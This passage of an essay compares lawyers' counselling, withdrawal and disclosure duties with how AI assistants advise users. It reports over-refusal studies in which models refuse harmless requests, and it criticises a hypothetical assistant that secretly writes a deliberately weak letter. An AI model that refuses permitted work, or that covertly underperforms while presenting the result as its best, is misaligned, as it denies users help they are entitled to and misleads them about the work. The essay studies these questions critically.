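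Mrs. Jones reversed her decision within minutes, although nothing about her case had changed. The story can't show how much the order of the points, the friend's confidence, or his having spoken last contributed to the reversal. But each lawyer got the decision he favoured without telling her what to do.

A defender of neutrality could reply that both men did the job badly. Simon agrees that they were rushed, but he doesn't think haste fully explains their advice. They told Mrs. Jones about jail but never mentioned that she could accuse the police of discrimination, although he thinks success with that defence was at least as likely as jail. He thinks most lawyers would have made the same choice, partly because they habitually take official penalties more seriously than grievances. A lawyer has to choose what to tell a client, and to choose well she has to form a view of what matters to that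 client, which neutrality was supposed to make unnecessary.

Mrs. Jones had also asked Simon to decide for her. He withheld the advice she most wanted, in the name of her right to choose. He compares this with the relief he felt when a paediatrician, after a long and oppressive list of probabilities, told him she had given her own child the whooping cough vaccine.

Simon argues that careful versions of paternalism and respect for client autonomy are hard to tell apart, because both require the lawyer to learn who the client is and help her past fear and confusion. He thinks that in many legal decisions, people can't judge whether a choice is autonomous without considering, at least in part, whether it is good for the person. He doesn't conclude that lawyers should be paternalists.

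This is persuasive about Mrs. Jones, but Simon seems wrong to conclude that he and his friend should have left jail out, or told her there was no chance of it. He had once given that assurance to a sobbing client accused of welfare fraud, without knowing the law or the local practice. Mrs. Jones would have been calmer, but she would have taken a risk without knowing it existed. Lawyers can avoid false reassurance even if some influence may be unavoidable. The two lawyers could also have told her that they disagreed and why. She would then have heard both ways of framing the offer and known that each reflected one lawyer's view.

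A lawyer who withholds an opinion can fail a client badly. Steven Zeidman's *To Plead or Not to Plead* (1998), which Open Casebook excerpts beside Simon's essay, describes the case of Oscar Boria. His lawyer told him that his chances at trial were slim but never said whether he should accept a plea offer of one to three years. Boria went to trial and got twenty years to life. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution entitled him to his lawyer's opinion.

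In Zeidman's other case, which is worse, Hernando Williams's lawyers spent more than a year using psychological information about him to make him plead guilty to murder, though no bargain was on offer. A jury sentenced him to death. One of the lawyers later testified, "We took advantage of our client", but the court upheld the plea. Zeidman wants defence lawyers to advise clients, and to urge a choice when the answer is clear, but to do so openly, give their reasons and let the client decide.

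### What someone "really" wants

If Mrs. Jones typed the prosecutor's offer into an AI assistant and asked what to do, the assistant would also have to put some consideration last in its answer. It would know less about her than Simon did, since it wouldn't see her face or her minister.

In the October 2026 Model Spec passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. It also warns against the opposite failure, a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, because such a model is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee. As with the angry email, OpenAI wants the model to help the user reflect without deciding for them, and it applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being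 idiots and then let them be idiots.

The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, whom Simon discusses, defended a kind of paternalism in which a lawyer may act against a client's stated choice when he is convinced that it doesn't express who she is, for example because she is afraid. OpenAI allows its model to form the same kind of view about a user, but the model may only tell her about it.

The assistant could tell Mrs. Jones that she seems to care about clearing her name, and ask whether she could live with a deal that didn't do that. It would be deciding for her if she asked for a letter accepting the offer and it wrote one that stalled, or if it didn't tell her that she could have the record sealed.

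This distinction is clear about what the model may do, but less clear about its effects. A question about clearing her name is very close to Simon's remark about total justice, which changed her mind at once. The assistant can reduce, but not remove, the risk of swaying her by saying it is guessing at her priorities and by giving the risk of a trial equal prominence. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how much influence still counts as helping someone reflect.

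### How often models refuse harmless requests

Refusals are easier to count than instances of framing. Researchers test for wrongful refusals with requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets once through each of six models in August 2026. The sets' makers had labelled 5,914 of the prompts harmless. Two other models, from different companies than the one under test, classified every reply, and Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if both classified it as one. Jordan kept a separate count of requests that a company's safety filter, rather than the model itself, had blocked.

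XSTest, a set from 2023, is now mostly of historical interest, because every model refused fewer than 3% of its prompts. Two sets from 2025 are still difficult:

| Model | Refused on FalseReject (1,187 prompts) | Refused on EvoRefuse (582 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 5.0% |
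| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.2% | 2.7% |

These percentages cover only refusals the models wrote. Anthropic's filter blocked Opus 5 on a further 13.0% of FalseReject prompts and 10.1% of EvoRefuse prompts. Across all 7,664 prompts, including the harmful ones, the filter stopped Opus 5 794 times and the model refused 790 times. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 such blocks, and the two smallest models had none. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biology research prompts, counts blocked requests as refusals. That makes sense for measuring whether users get help, since a blocked user gets none. Jordan counts them separately, which is better for judging the model's own decisions.

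The figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet a wrongful refusal, because the test sets were designed to provoke such refusals. The figures may also be slightly high. When one of the paper's authors labelled 100 replies by hand, most of the judges' errors were cases where the model had helped but the judge called the reply a refusal.

Models refuse much more often when a request involves breaking a rule, even a bad one. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on invented requests for help evading rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. Some requests concerned a housing policy that discriminated against families. The researchers discarded cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse.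 GPT-5.4 judged the answers. The models refused 75.4% of the time, although in 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience.

Some of these requests weren't for lawful help, so the objection's first premise doesn't cover them. But neither Luban nor Simon would defend refusing any of the requests without considering the rule at issue. Simon's lawyer would ask what the rule was for and whether the person imposing it had the authority to do so. Luban's would ask who gets hurt if the user breaks it. A model that identifies the problem with a rule and enforces it anyway behaves more like the categorical rule-follower both of them criticised. Refusing the shopkeeper also overrides him without protecting anyone.

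### Which interventions the objection rules out

The clearest wrong is steering the client without saying so, whether for the client's good or a third party's. Mrs. Jones's lawyers found that some steering is unavoidable, so the fair test is whether it would still work if the adviser described it. Simon could have told Mrs. Jones, "I'm ending with justice because I think you care about it," and she could have corrected him. Williams's lawyers could hardly have told him what they were doing with his psychological records.

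Secretly doing poor work fails the same test. Suppose an assistant disapproves of the landlord's offer to his tenant, so it writes the landlord a deliberately weak letter and presents it as its best work. The landlord doesn't know that he should look for help elsewhere, so he is worse off than if the assistant had refused. The tenant's interests could justify refusing to write the letter, but they don't justify deceiving the landlord about its quality.

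Refusal is harder to judge because whether it is justified depends on whom it protects and what else the user can do. If an assistant won't write Mrs. Jones's acceptance letter because it thinks she deserves a trial, it is withholding help to push her towards what it thinks is good for her, and she has good reason to resent that. If it won't write the landlord's letter, it isn't being paternalistic. His right to make the offer doesn't entitle him to the assistant's help, and he can write the letter himself in ten minutes. The case for refusing is weaker if the user has nowhere else to turn or if the assistant won't explain why it refused.

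*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found 144 refusals without reasons from GPT-4o, an older model, and 72% of them were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons. A landlord who knows the reason for a refusal can reply that his tenant's lawyer has already explained her rights, and the assistant can then reverse its refusal.

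The objection doesn't apply to open disagreement, because the client hears it, can answer it and still decides. But disagreement can become oppressive if it never stops. In another essay that Open Casebook reprints, the defence lawyer Abbe Smith (2007) describes Benny, a nineteen-year-old facing an armed carjacking charge who wouldn't take a favourable plea. Her colleagues pestered him for months while he sat in jail, until he took it. Smith thinks lawyers should do "almost anything" to change a young client's mind when he is about to lose years of his life for no good reason. She may have been right about Benny, whom her team knew well and whose judgement was still immature. An AI assistant rarely knows its user that well, and has much less justification for continuing to argue after it has made its point.

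## Collaborative counselling between hired gun and guru

Two American law professors, Thomas Shaffer and Robert Cochran, wanted lawyers neither to withhold their opinion of what a client should do, as Simon did with Mrs. Jones, nor to keep pressing it, as Benny's lawyers did. *Lawyers as Strangers and Friends* (Shaffer and Cochran, 1995), a reply to a critical reviewer, sorts lawyers by who controls the representation and whether the interests of anyone besides the client matter.

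| | The lawyer decides | The client decides |
|---|---|---|
| Only the client's interests count | Godfather | Hired gun |
| Other people's interests count too | Guru | Friend |

In Shaffer and Cochran's account, the godfather makes the client's decisions and ignores the effects on other people. The hired gun also ignores those effects, but follows the client's orders. The guru cares about other people and decides for the client what is right. The friend raises the moral issues and discusses them with the client, who then decides. Shaffer and Cochran use "friend" only as an analogy and don't expect lawyers to befriend every client.

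Shaffer and Cochran first published this scheme in a 1994 textbook, *Lawyers, Clients, and Moral Responsibility*. In 1995 they wrote that the friend resolves moral issues with the client, which left it unclear who prevails if lawyer and client still disagree. In the textbook's third edition, Organ, Shaffer and Cochran rename the godfather the "Autocrat" and call the friend's client "the ultimate decision-maker".

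The hired gun closely resembles the lawyer of the partisan ideal, but Luban and Simon are harder to classify. In *Symposium*, Cochran, Rhode and colleagues (2003) debated the question at a meeting of law teachers. Cochran put Luban, Simon and Deborah Rhode in a "directive" school, close to the guru. He complained that ordinary clients can't follow the legal reasoning that Simon's idea of justice requires, so they have no part in the moral decision. Rhode objected that a lawyer who refuses to help isn't necessarily imposing her values, since the client can still go to another lawyer.

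Rhode has a point, especially about Luban, whose lawyer argues with clients and expects to learn from them. Shaffer and Cochran's lawyer as friend also withdraws if she thinks the client wants her to do something morally wrong. She differs from a guru mainly in that she will help the client carry out a choice she wouldn't have made herself but doesn't consider wrong.

Cochran gave two reasons for preferring collaborative counselling to the guru's approach. The lawyer may be mistaken, and lawyer and client are more likely to notice a mistake if they talk the decision through. Clients also become better people by making moral decisions, much as athletes improve by training, and the guru deprives them of that practice.

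### Client-centred counselling

*Client-Centered Counseling* (Dinerstein, 1990) describes traditional legal advice as close to a monologue. The lawyer fitted the problem into a legal category, recommended a course of action and expected little from the client. David Binder and Susan Price proposed client-centred counselling as an alternative in a 1977 textbook that 94 law schools eventually adopted. In this approach, the lawyer tries to make sure that the decision is really the client's.

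As Cochran describes the method, the lawyer and client list the options on a sheet of paper, along with each option's consequences "to the client". The lawyer asks questions to bring out those consequences and sorts the answers into advantages and disadvantages, but stays neutral. The client then chooses the option likely to satisfy him most.

Cochran mainly objects that the sheet covers only the client. In one textbook's example, a client is thinking of suing a neighbour over a zoning violation. The listed consequences include the time, the legal fees, having to testify and the strain on relations with the neighbour, but not the neighbour's own losses. The sheet also has no obvious place for a client's belief that some things are wrong however much he would gain from them. So although the method is meant to be neutral, it nudges people towards selfish choices.

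Client-centred lawyers may still object if the client makes a choice they think is morally wrong. Shaffer and Cochran think the objection comes too late, because the lawyer has just spent the meeting helping the client look at the matter from his own side.

At the symposium, Paul Tremblay defended client-centred counselling but argued for limits on the lawyer's neutrality. Whether to settle a case depends partly on how much risk the client can live with, which the client knows better than any lawyer. The client has no such special knowledge of harm to other people, and the lawyer may see it more clearly. On Tremblay's argument, a lawyer could keep Binder and Price's sheet and add a column for effects on other people.

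*The Counselor-at-Law* (Cochran, DiPippa and Peters, 2014) describes a collaborative model in which the client controls most decisions, but the lawyer structures the process and gives advice intended to lead to a wise decision. Cochran accepts that a client-centred approach may be enough when a poor client faces a rich opponent, because the opponent will have plenty of lawyers for protection. He worries about wealthy clients whose opponents have no lawyer.

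### The conversation in order

The lawyer first finds out what the client wants and cares about. Kruse (2011) argues in *Engaged Client-Centered Representation and the Moral Foundations of the Lawyer-Client Relationship* that legal training can get in the way. Lawyers learn to sort a client's story into claims and defences, and then tend to value legal rights more highly than the client would. For example, if a woman mostly wants to stay on speaking terms with her brother, her lawyer may still treat her as a plaintiff with a strong case against him.

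Next, the lawyer sets out the options and asks of each, "Who gets hurt?" Shaffer and Cochran's model lawyer, the fictional Ann Welch, represents a family opposing a zoning change that would let a home for men with intellectual disabilities open in their neighbourhood. She asks how much value the family's house would lose and also arranges for the family to visit the men.

The reviewer, Jack Sammons, called the visit manipulative. Shaffer and Cochran replied that bringing the men to the law office on their best behaviour would have been manipulative, whereas visiting the men at home might have confirmed the family's fears. They are right that showing clients more facts is different from distorting the facts. But they also recommend such meetings to create empathy, so Welch was choosing which facts the family would feel most strongly. She should tell the family that creating empathy is one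 reason for the visit.

The lawyer then asks the client a moral question, such as "What would be fair?", so that the client can answer from his own values. Shaffer and Cochran fault another lawyer in the book, Jaramillo, for telling his client about moral concerns instead of asking. The client can probably avoid paying an estate agent's commission because a law requires some agreements to be in writing, and Jaramillo wonders aloud whether it would be just to use that law. If he had asked, the client might have raised a question Jaramillo missed, whether the commission was fair in the first place.

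After that, the client decides. Welch would have looked for a compromise if the house had been hers, but she doesn't think the family would be wrong to fight the zoning change, so she will represent them either way.

Finally, the lawyer says openly what she will not do. Shaffer and Cochran compare three friends. The first discovers that his son is selling drugs and asks you whether to turn him in. You would probably support him whatever he decided. If the second were selling drugs himself, you might oppose him strongly and keep your distance. If the third planned to bomb a federal building, you might report him. Shaffer and Cochran think most moral problems in a law office resemble the first friend's.

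This last step often shouldn't wait until the end. She should mention the limit when the option first comes up, and she may have to repeat some earlier steps. CALI's *Client Counseling*, a textbook chapter for law students, describes counselling as a series of conversations that continues as the facts and the client's goals change.

### A custody dispute

Suppose a father is separating from his wife, and their two children live mostly with her. Three years ago she was treated for severe depression. He wants his lawyer to demand her therapist's records and build the case around her illness. Suppose too that the law lets him ask for the records.

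A hired gun would tell him how well it might work. "The judge may not give us everything, but she'll be frightened of what's in there. She may well settle before the hearing."

A guru would refuse to use the mother's depression against her and would tell the client, "The children need both of you, so we'll offer alternate weeks." This may be good advice, but the guru hasn't asked whether the children are safe with their mother.

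A collaborator would start by asking the father what he fears most. He says he is afraid of becoming a visitor in his children's lives. She asks what he would like an ordinary week to look like a year from now, and he describes school runs, weekday dinners and an ex-wife he can ring when one of the children has a fever.

She then tells him they could demand the records, ask for an independent evaluation of both parents, or propose a weekday schedule before filing anything. She explains how each option would affect his chances in court and what it might do to everyone else. "If we go after the records, she may stop being honest with her therapist. The children may find out. And you'd still need to ring her about the fever."

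Then she asks, "Has she had any trouble looking after them since she recovered?" and, once he has answered, "So what would be fair?" He might describe an evening last spring when he found the children alone and couldn't wake their mother. In that case the records might help protect them, and the guru's refusal would have been a mistake. If nothing like that has happened, he may realise that he was planning to use their mother's illness only because it would work.

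Before the client chooses, the lawyer tells him what she will and won't do: "If you're worried about their safety, I'll ask for the records. But I won't suggest to the court that she's a danger to them if you've told me she isn't."

### What the collaborative model takes for granted

This conversation might take an hour, and the father has to trust the lawyer enough to admit what he is afraid of. Cochran concedes that lawyers who bill by the hour or carry heavy legal aid caseloads have little time for it. He also thinks it takes wisdom, which comes partly with age. Kimberly O'Leary, who spoke from the audience at the symposium, thought most law students were too inexperienced to give valuable moral advice.

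O'Leary would have lawyers choose their method according to whether they or the client has more power. They would be client-centred with a weaker client, a friend to an equal and directive with a stronger client. Cochran prefers to keep the friend model and vary how hard the lawyer presses, depending on the balance of power, whether the client can go elsewhere and how much danger other people face. He points out that lawyers are tempted to do the opposite, hurrying poor clients into decisions and deferring to rich ones.

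The model also needs a client who is willing to talk. Some family lawyers practise a related method, also called collaborative, in which both spouses promise to disclose all relevant information and to try to settle out of court. If they don't settle, the lawyers can't represent them in further proceedings. Rhode found this promising, but noted that the people who most need ethical advice are probably among the least likely to sign up, and that the children have no representative. The father's children weren't in his lawyer's office either.

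Even a willing client gives only his own account. Tremblay pointed out that clients rarely present a plain injustice. The rich man who won't repay his debt has a story about why he doesn't owe it, and his lawyer will tend to believe him, because people interpret unclear facts in their own favour. If the lawyer in the custody case asks who gets hurt, the father will describe his wife as he sees her. Rhode feared that empathy with clients would make lawyers even more likely to accept such accounts. The energy company Enron provided more than 7% of the revenue of its law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which described Enron's misleading accounting as "creative and aggressive". The father's lawyer would probably learn more from an independent evaluation than from asking him more sympathetic questions.

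Friendliness can also hide pressure. Sammons feared that the lawyer-as-friend would be a guru without realising it, and Shaffer and Cochran accept the risk. They acknowledge that the philosopher Martin Buber thought moral counselling within a professional relationship would always be parental. A father who needs his lawyer's help for the next six months may drop his demand for the records only to keep her good opinion. He could resist a guru's order more easily because he would recognise it as one. The lawyer can lessen the pressure by making clear that her view is only an opinion and, if it's true, telling him that she will work just as hard whichever option he picks.

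The hardest case is a client who understands the harm and wants to go ahead. Suppose the father agrees that his wife is a good mother, but wants the records so that he can frighten her into giving up the house. The lawyer has asked who gets hurt and he has told her, so if she keeps asking, she is badgering him. Shaffer and Cochran would let the lawyer withdraw if she thinks the plan is morally wrong, and Cochran says that a lawyer may sometimes reveal a client's secret when lives are at risk. These answers are sensible, but much the same as Luban's. Conversation helps lawyer and client find out whether they disagree, but it doesn't settle what she should do if the disagreement remains, or how she should withdraw.

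### What an AI assistant can use

Suppose the father instead asks an AI assistant to draft the demand for the records. The assistant can't spend an hour learning what he is afraid of in a single exchange, but it could write the draft, mention that he could ask for an independent evaluation instead, and explain briefly how each might affect the children. It could also ask whether his wife has had any trouble looking after them since she recovered, because the answer would change the letter. That is probably a better question than "What would be fair?", which could sound like a rebuke from a chatbot he has only just started using.

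The assistant will usually find it hard to adjust for power as Cochran recommends, since it can't tell whether the father is frightened and alone or already has three lawyers. But the request shows that two children are involved, and the assistant would do better to base how firmly it speaks on the possible harm than on a guess about his status. It should also remember that a chatbot's moral advice can sway people more than they realise.

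An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can do more of what the collaborator does. Suppose the user wrote in March that he didn't want the children caught in the middle. The assistant can remind him of this and ask how the demand for the records fits with it. Shaffer and Cochran think a lawyer may be at her best when she asks questions that send a client back to his own moral tradition, and the assistant's question would appeal to a value the user had already expressed.

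But the assistant chooses which memories to mention. He may have written something much angrier in May, or learned something since March that changed his mind. The assistant should remind him what he said and when, and ask whether he still feels that way, rather than quietly soften the letter as a guru might.

Long tasks leave the least room for conversation. Suppose the father gives an AI agent access to years of family email and has it assemble his evidence overnight. While he is asleep, it finds a message in which his wife describes the worst week of her illness. The agent has to do most of its talking with him before or after the task. Before starting, it could ask him what to do with medical information and tell him that it won't quote her messages out of context. If it didn't ask, it could leave this message out of the draft, finish the rest, and ask at the top of its report how to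 handle it.

That works only if he reads the report before anyone else sees the evidence. If he has also told the agent to send everything to his wife's lawyer by eight, the agent will be deciding for him whether to include the message. So it should ask him at the start whether he wants to check the evidence before it goes out.

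## How lawyers may leave a client, quietly or with a signal

Suppose the father insists on demanding his wife's medical records to frighten her into giving up the house, and his lawyer wants to withdraw. The lawyer has to find out whether the rules allow it, whether a court must agree, and what she may tell anyone. In most American states, a local version of the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.16 governs these questions.

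### When a lawyer must leave and when she may

The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* (2023) sets out the current text. A lawyer must turn down a client, or stop representing one, in four situations:

- The work would break the professional rules or other law.
- Her physical or mental condition seriously impairs her ability to do it.
- The client dismisses her.
- The client wants to use her services to commit or further a crime or fraud, and persists after she has explained the limits on what she can do.

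The rule also lists grounds on which a lawyer may choose to leave. One lets her leave for any reason if her departure won't materially harm the client's interests. The ABA's ethics committee interpreted this ground in April 2025, according to *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal From Attorney-Client Relationship* (Moses, 2025). Law Week Colorado's *ABA Ethics Committee Issues Guidance on Terminating Client Representations* reports that the committee would let a lawyer drop one client to take on another, provided this doesn't harm the first client's matter.

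Other grounds apply even if the lawyer's leaving harms the client. She may leave if he has used her services for a crime or fraud, or if he doesn't pay her after a warning. The most important ground for a moral activist is that the client "insists upon taking action that the lawyer considers repugnant" or with which she fundamentally disagrees. The action needn't be illegal, so the father's lawyer could leave on this ground. She should object to the plan first, though, since he can hardly insist on something she has never questioned.

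Lawyers often suspect a crime without being sure of it. The Alaska Bar Association's *Proposed Amendments to Alaska Rules of Professional Conduct 1.2 and 1.16* explains that a lawyer may leave if she reasonably believes there is a crime and must leave if she knows there is. She must also leave if she is deliberately ignorant, meaning that she avoids investigating because she doesn't want her suspicions confirmed. The North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* (2025) is stricter, requiring a lawyer to try to withdraw once she reasonably believes that the work will break the law.

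In August 2023, the American Bar Association added the duty to leave over a client's crime or fraud and a duty to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation". The vote was 216 to 102, according to Money Laundering News' *American Bar Association Revises Model Rule of Professional Conduct* (2023). The main concern was money laundering. A criminal can pay money into a lawyer's client account for a property purchase, let the purchase collapse and ask for the money back, so that it appears to come from a law firm.

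How much the lawyer must ask depends on the risk, and she must ask again if the facts change. In the association's example, a client who has always bought local property with loans from a local bank now wants a chain of companies in another state and wants to pass the money through the lawyer's account.

The North Dakota judge who introduced the amendment says in the ABA Journal's *House of Delegates amends rule to address anti-money-laundering efforts* that it "makes explicit what is already a lawyer's duty". The law firm Stinson LLP (2023) was less sure that the duty already existed, because lawyers had generally believed they had to investigate only after noticing a warning sign. Stinson seems right about the wording, since a lawyer who must inquire into every representation can't wait for a warning sign. The City lawyers who told Vaughan and Oakley that they took deals at face value would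 find this rule uncomfortable.

Most states have not adopted the new text. The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) lists six jurisdictions with similar changes by March 2026: Wyoming, Arizona, Oregon, North Dakota, Maryland and Massachusetts. The committee wanted to change only D.C.'s official comments, because it thought the rules already included the duty.

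### Asking the court, and handing over

If a case is already in court, the lawyer usually has to notify the judge or get permission to leave. The judge can order her to stay even if she has a good reason to go. This protects a client whose hearing is next week, but the judge may ask for the lawyer's reasons, which she may have to keep secret.

A lawyer who needs to withdraw without revealing why usually tells the judge that "professional considerations" require it, and under the official comments the judge should ordinarily accept that statement. Under the State Bar of California's draft *Formal Opinion Interim No. 12-0001* (2014), a lawyer whom the court orders to explain herself, perhaps in private, may disclose only as much as is reasonably necessary to show that she needs to withdraw. But an experienced judge who hears just the usual statement shortly before a trial may still guess that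 the client has lied or is planning to.

A departing lawyer must take reasonable steps to protect the client. She gives him notice and time to find another lawyer, returns his papers and refunds any fee she hasn't earned. She may keep papers as security for an unpaid bill only as far as other law allows. These duties apply even if he dismissed her unfairly.

If the first lawyer does all this properly, the father's next lawyer will have the whole file and can demand the records within days. The first lawyer will have avoided taking part in a plan she found repugnant, but the children's mother will be no better off.

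### OPM Leasing

A quiet departure can do much more damage when the client is committing fraud. OPM Leasing Services, a New York company, bought computers with borrowed money and leased them to large businesses. Its lenders accepted the lease payments as security. Its owners, Myron Goodman and his brother-in-law Mordecai Weissman, invented leases, inflated real ones and borrowed more than once against the same computer. Taylor reports in *Ethics and The Law* that they eventually pleaded guilty to defrauding lenders of more than $210 million.

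The law firm Singer Hutner Levine & Seeman had been OPM's general counsel since 1971. It wrote legal opinions and prepared the documents for OPM's loans, and one of its members sat on the company's board until August 1980. OPM came to provide more than half of the firm's income.

In June 1980 Goodman told Joseph Hutner, a partner in the firm, that he had done something seriously wrong, but he wouldn't give details. An accountant who had discovered the fraud had described it in a letter to Hutner, but Goodman got the letter back before Hutner read it. The firm consulted two experts on legal ethics, who advised that it could keep working for OPM, had to keep the past fraud secret, and could rely on Goodman's assurance that the fraud had stopped. The firm had Goodman certify that new deals were genuine, and it kept closing loans for OPM through the summer, some of which were also fraudulent.

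Goodman had been promising his lawyers for years, sometimes in tears, that his wrongdoing was over. Taylor writes that they believed him, "or, at least, they had acted as though they believed him".

In September the firm learned that Goodman had lied again, and it resigned. It left gradually to avoid damaging OPM, and finished handing over its work in December. Peter Fishbein, a partner at Kaye Scholer, the firm taking over, asked Hutner whether there was anything he should know. Hutner, who had been advised to keep the secret, didn't mention the fraud. Kaye Scholer then unknowingly closed more fraudulent loans.

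The fraud came to light early in 1981, and OPM filed for bankruptcy in March. On 10 June a bankruptcy judge ordered Singer Hutner to tell the trustee, who now ran the company, everything it knew from its work for OPM. Goodman appealed, but Weinfeld (1981) upheld the order in *In Re OPM Leasing Services, Inc*. The right to keep those communications private belonged to the company, so the trustee could waive it over Goodman's objection. In December 1982 Goodman was sentenced to twelve years and Weissman to ten.

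Some lenders accused Singer Hutner of complicity. Koniak told a Senate committee that the trustee's report had detailed how much OPM's lawyers knew and helped (*Testimony of Prof. Susan P. Koniak*, 2002).

The firm's two decisions should be judged separately. Its decision to stay in June is very hard to defend. Goodman had just admitted serious wrongdoing and refused to describe it, and his certificates were only more promises. The firm could have called the companies named in the leases and asked whether the leases existed.

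Keeping quiet in September had more support in the rules. The NYCLA's *Ethics Opinion 686* (1991) quotes the code of that period, under which a lawyer had to reveal a client's fraud to the victim if the client wouldn't put it right, "except when the information is protected as a confidence or secret". The association added that exception in 1974, and it removed most of the duty, because lawyers usually learn of a client's fraud by working for the client. But confidentiality didn't require the firm to close any loans.

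### Disowning earlier work

After Singer Hutner left, its opinions were still in the lenders' files, and nobody reading them could tell that the firm no longer trusted the client. Noisy withdrawal deals with this problem. The lawyer leaves and tells the people relying on her work to stop relying on it, without saying why. For example, she might write to a bank, "I withdraw my opinion of 3 March."

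Noisy withdrawal began as a compromise that let lawyers hint at a client's financial fraud without revealing it. When the American Bar Association adopted its model rules in August 1983, it prohibited lawyers from revealing such fraud. *Rule 1.6 and the Noisy Withdrawal* describes widespread dissatisfaction with that prohibition, which led to an official comment. The comment allowed a lawyer to give notice that she had withdrawn and to disown "any opinion, document, affirmation, or the like".

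In 1992 the association's ethics committee explained in Formal Opinion 92-366 how this should work. Suppose a lawyer has assured a bank that her client's sales contracts are valid, and then learns that the client made them up. She must stop any work that would help the fraud continue. If the client is still using her assurance to deceive the bank, or plans to, she may disown it, even though the bank will probably guess why. If the fraud is over and the client won't use her work again, she may leave but may not disown the assurance. This limit doesn't help a bank that has already lost its money, so it makes sense only if the purpose is to stop the lawyer's work from helping a fraud, and compensating the victim is left to others.

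New York's code had a similar permission. New York Legal Ethics' *‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client’s Fraud* quotes the provision, which also covered an opinion that turned out to be based on materially inaccurate information, even if the client had not committed fraud.

Lawyers may also have a duty to disown their work. Spahn (2000) summarises another of the association's opinions, about a lawyer who represents a bank during an audit. If the bank lies to the auditor in front of her, she doesn't have to make a noisy withdrawal immediately, though she may eventually have to resign. If she learns that the bank will use her own work to commit a fraud, she must dissociate herself from that work.

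A noisy withdrawal reveals less than disclosure, but it may hurt the client at least as much. A bank will probably stop lending whether the lawyer tells it that the contracts are forged or only tells it to ignore her opinion. The vaguer message is also easier to misread, since the bank might think the lawyer is correcting a clerical error or suspect something worse than the truth. The client can't easily respond to suspicions that nobody has stated.

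The best argument for withdrawing with a signal is that the lawyer retracts only her own statements. For the same reason, it couldn't have helped David Spaulding. The defence lawyers in Minnesota had never vouched for his health, so they had nothing to retract, and he would have learned nothing about his aneurysm from their resignation.

Kaye Scholer, the firm Hutner had not warned, later had to defend its own silence about another client, Lincoln Savings. The Los Angeles Times' *Keeping Quiet in the Face of Fraud* agreed with Kaye Scholer that the firm had to keep Lincoln's overstated finances confidential, and blamed the American Bar Association for that obligation.

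### The exceptions of 2003

The association relented in August 2003, after the collapse of Enron, and added two exceptions to its confidentiality rule. A lawyer may now reveal information to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause someone substantial financial injury. She may also reveal it afterwards to prevent, reduce or repair the injury. In both cases the client must have used her services for the crime or fraud, and she may reveal only as much as she reasonably believes necessary.

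The exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it, but another model rule can make it a duty. That rule requires a lawyer to disclose an important fact to a third party when disclosure is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids it. If one of the exceptions applies, the confidentiality rule no longer forbids the disclosure, so a lawyer who can't otherwise avoid assisting the crime or fraud must disclose the fact.

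Under today's model rules, Hutner could have warned both the lenders and Fishbein. The exceptions for financial harm would not help a man in Spaulding's position whose injury was undervalued but not life-threatening, because the defence lawyers' silence in that case wasn't fraud.

### The SEC's proposal

After Enron, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent companies before it. On 21 November 2002, the SEC proposed making noisy withdrawal compulsory in some cases. Its *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) reproduces the main part of that proposal.

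A lawyer who found evidence of a serious violation would first report it inside the company, if necessary all the way to the board. If she got no adequate response, and reasonably believed that the violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial injury, she would have to act. A lawyer from an outside firm would have to:

1. withdraw at once, citing professional considerations;
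2. notify the SEC within one business day;
3. promptly disown anything in the company's filings that she had helped prepare and believed might be materially false or misleading.

An in-house lawyer could keep her job but would have to disown the filings. The company's chief legal officer would also have to tell any replacement that the previous lawyer had left because of professional considerations. Such a notice would have given Fishbein a reason to ask more questions.

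A lawyer can leave a court case discreetly by citing "professional considerations," but the same phrase in a letter to the SEC would have alerted the agency to a problem.

More commenters opposed the plan than supported it. Some argued that the SEC lacked the authority to impose it or that it would conflict with state ethics rules, and several foreign commenters said it would make them break the law at home. Others predicted that companies would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might learn about a violation. This last objection is the most serious, because lawyers who are kept out of those meetings can't dissuade their clients from breaking the law. William Simon disagreed with the opponents and wrote that "considerably more demanding reporting obligations" would be consistent with the most plausible view of a company's interest in confidentiality.

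In January 2003 the SEC adopted the duty to report inside the company and postponed the rest. It asked for more comments by 7 April and proposed a milder alternative, which would require withdrawal in fewer situations and have the company, rather than the lawyer, notify the SEC. It adopted neither version. The adopted rules allow but don't require a lawyer to reveal a company's confidences to the SEC to prevent a serious violation.

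### What a proper departure requires

These rules share five principles, which are also relevant to AI agents that stop work or report their users. A lawyer's response should be in proportion to the wrong. She should warn the client before she acts, do him as little harm as she can, and not use his secrets against him. Where a court is involved, it should be able to review her decision to withdraw.

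Moral activism would relax the requirement of proportion the most. The rules let a lawyer leave over conduct she finds repugnant, but let her reveal secrets only in a few situations, such as a danger to life or a serious financial fraud. Luban's standard for breaking confidences also covers lawful wrongs, so it might let the father's lawyer tell the wife that her husband doesn't really think she is a danger to the children.

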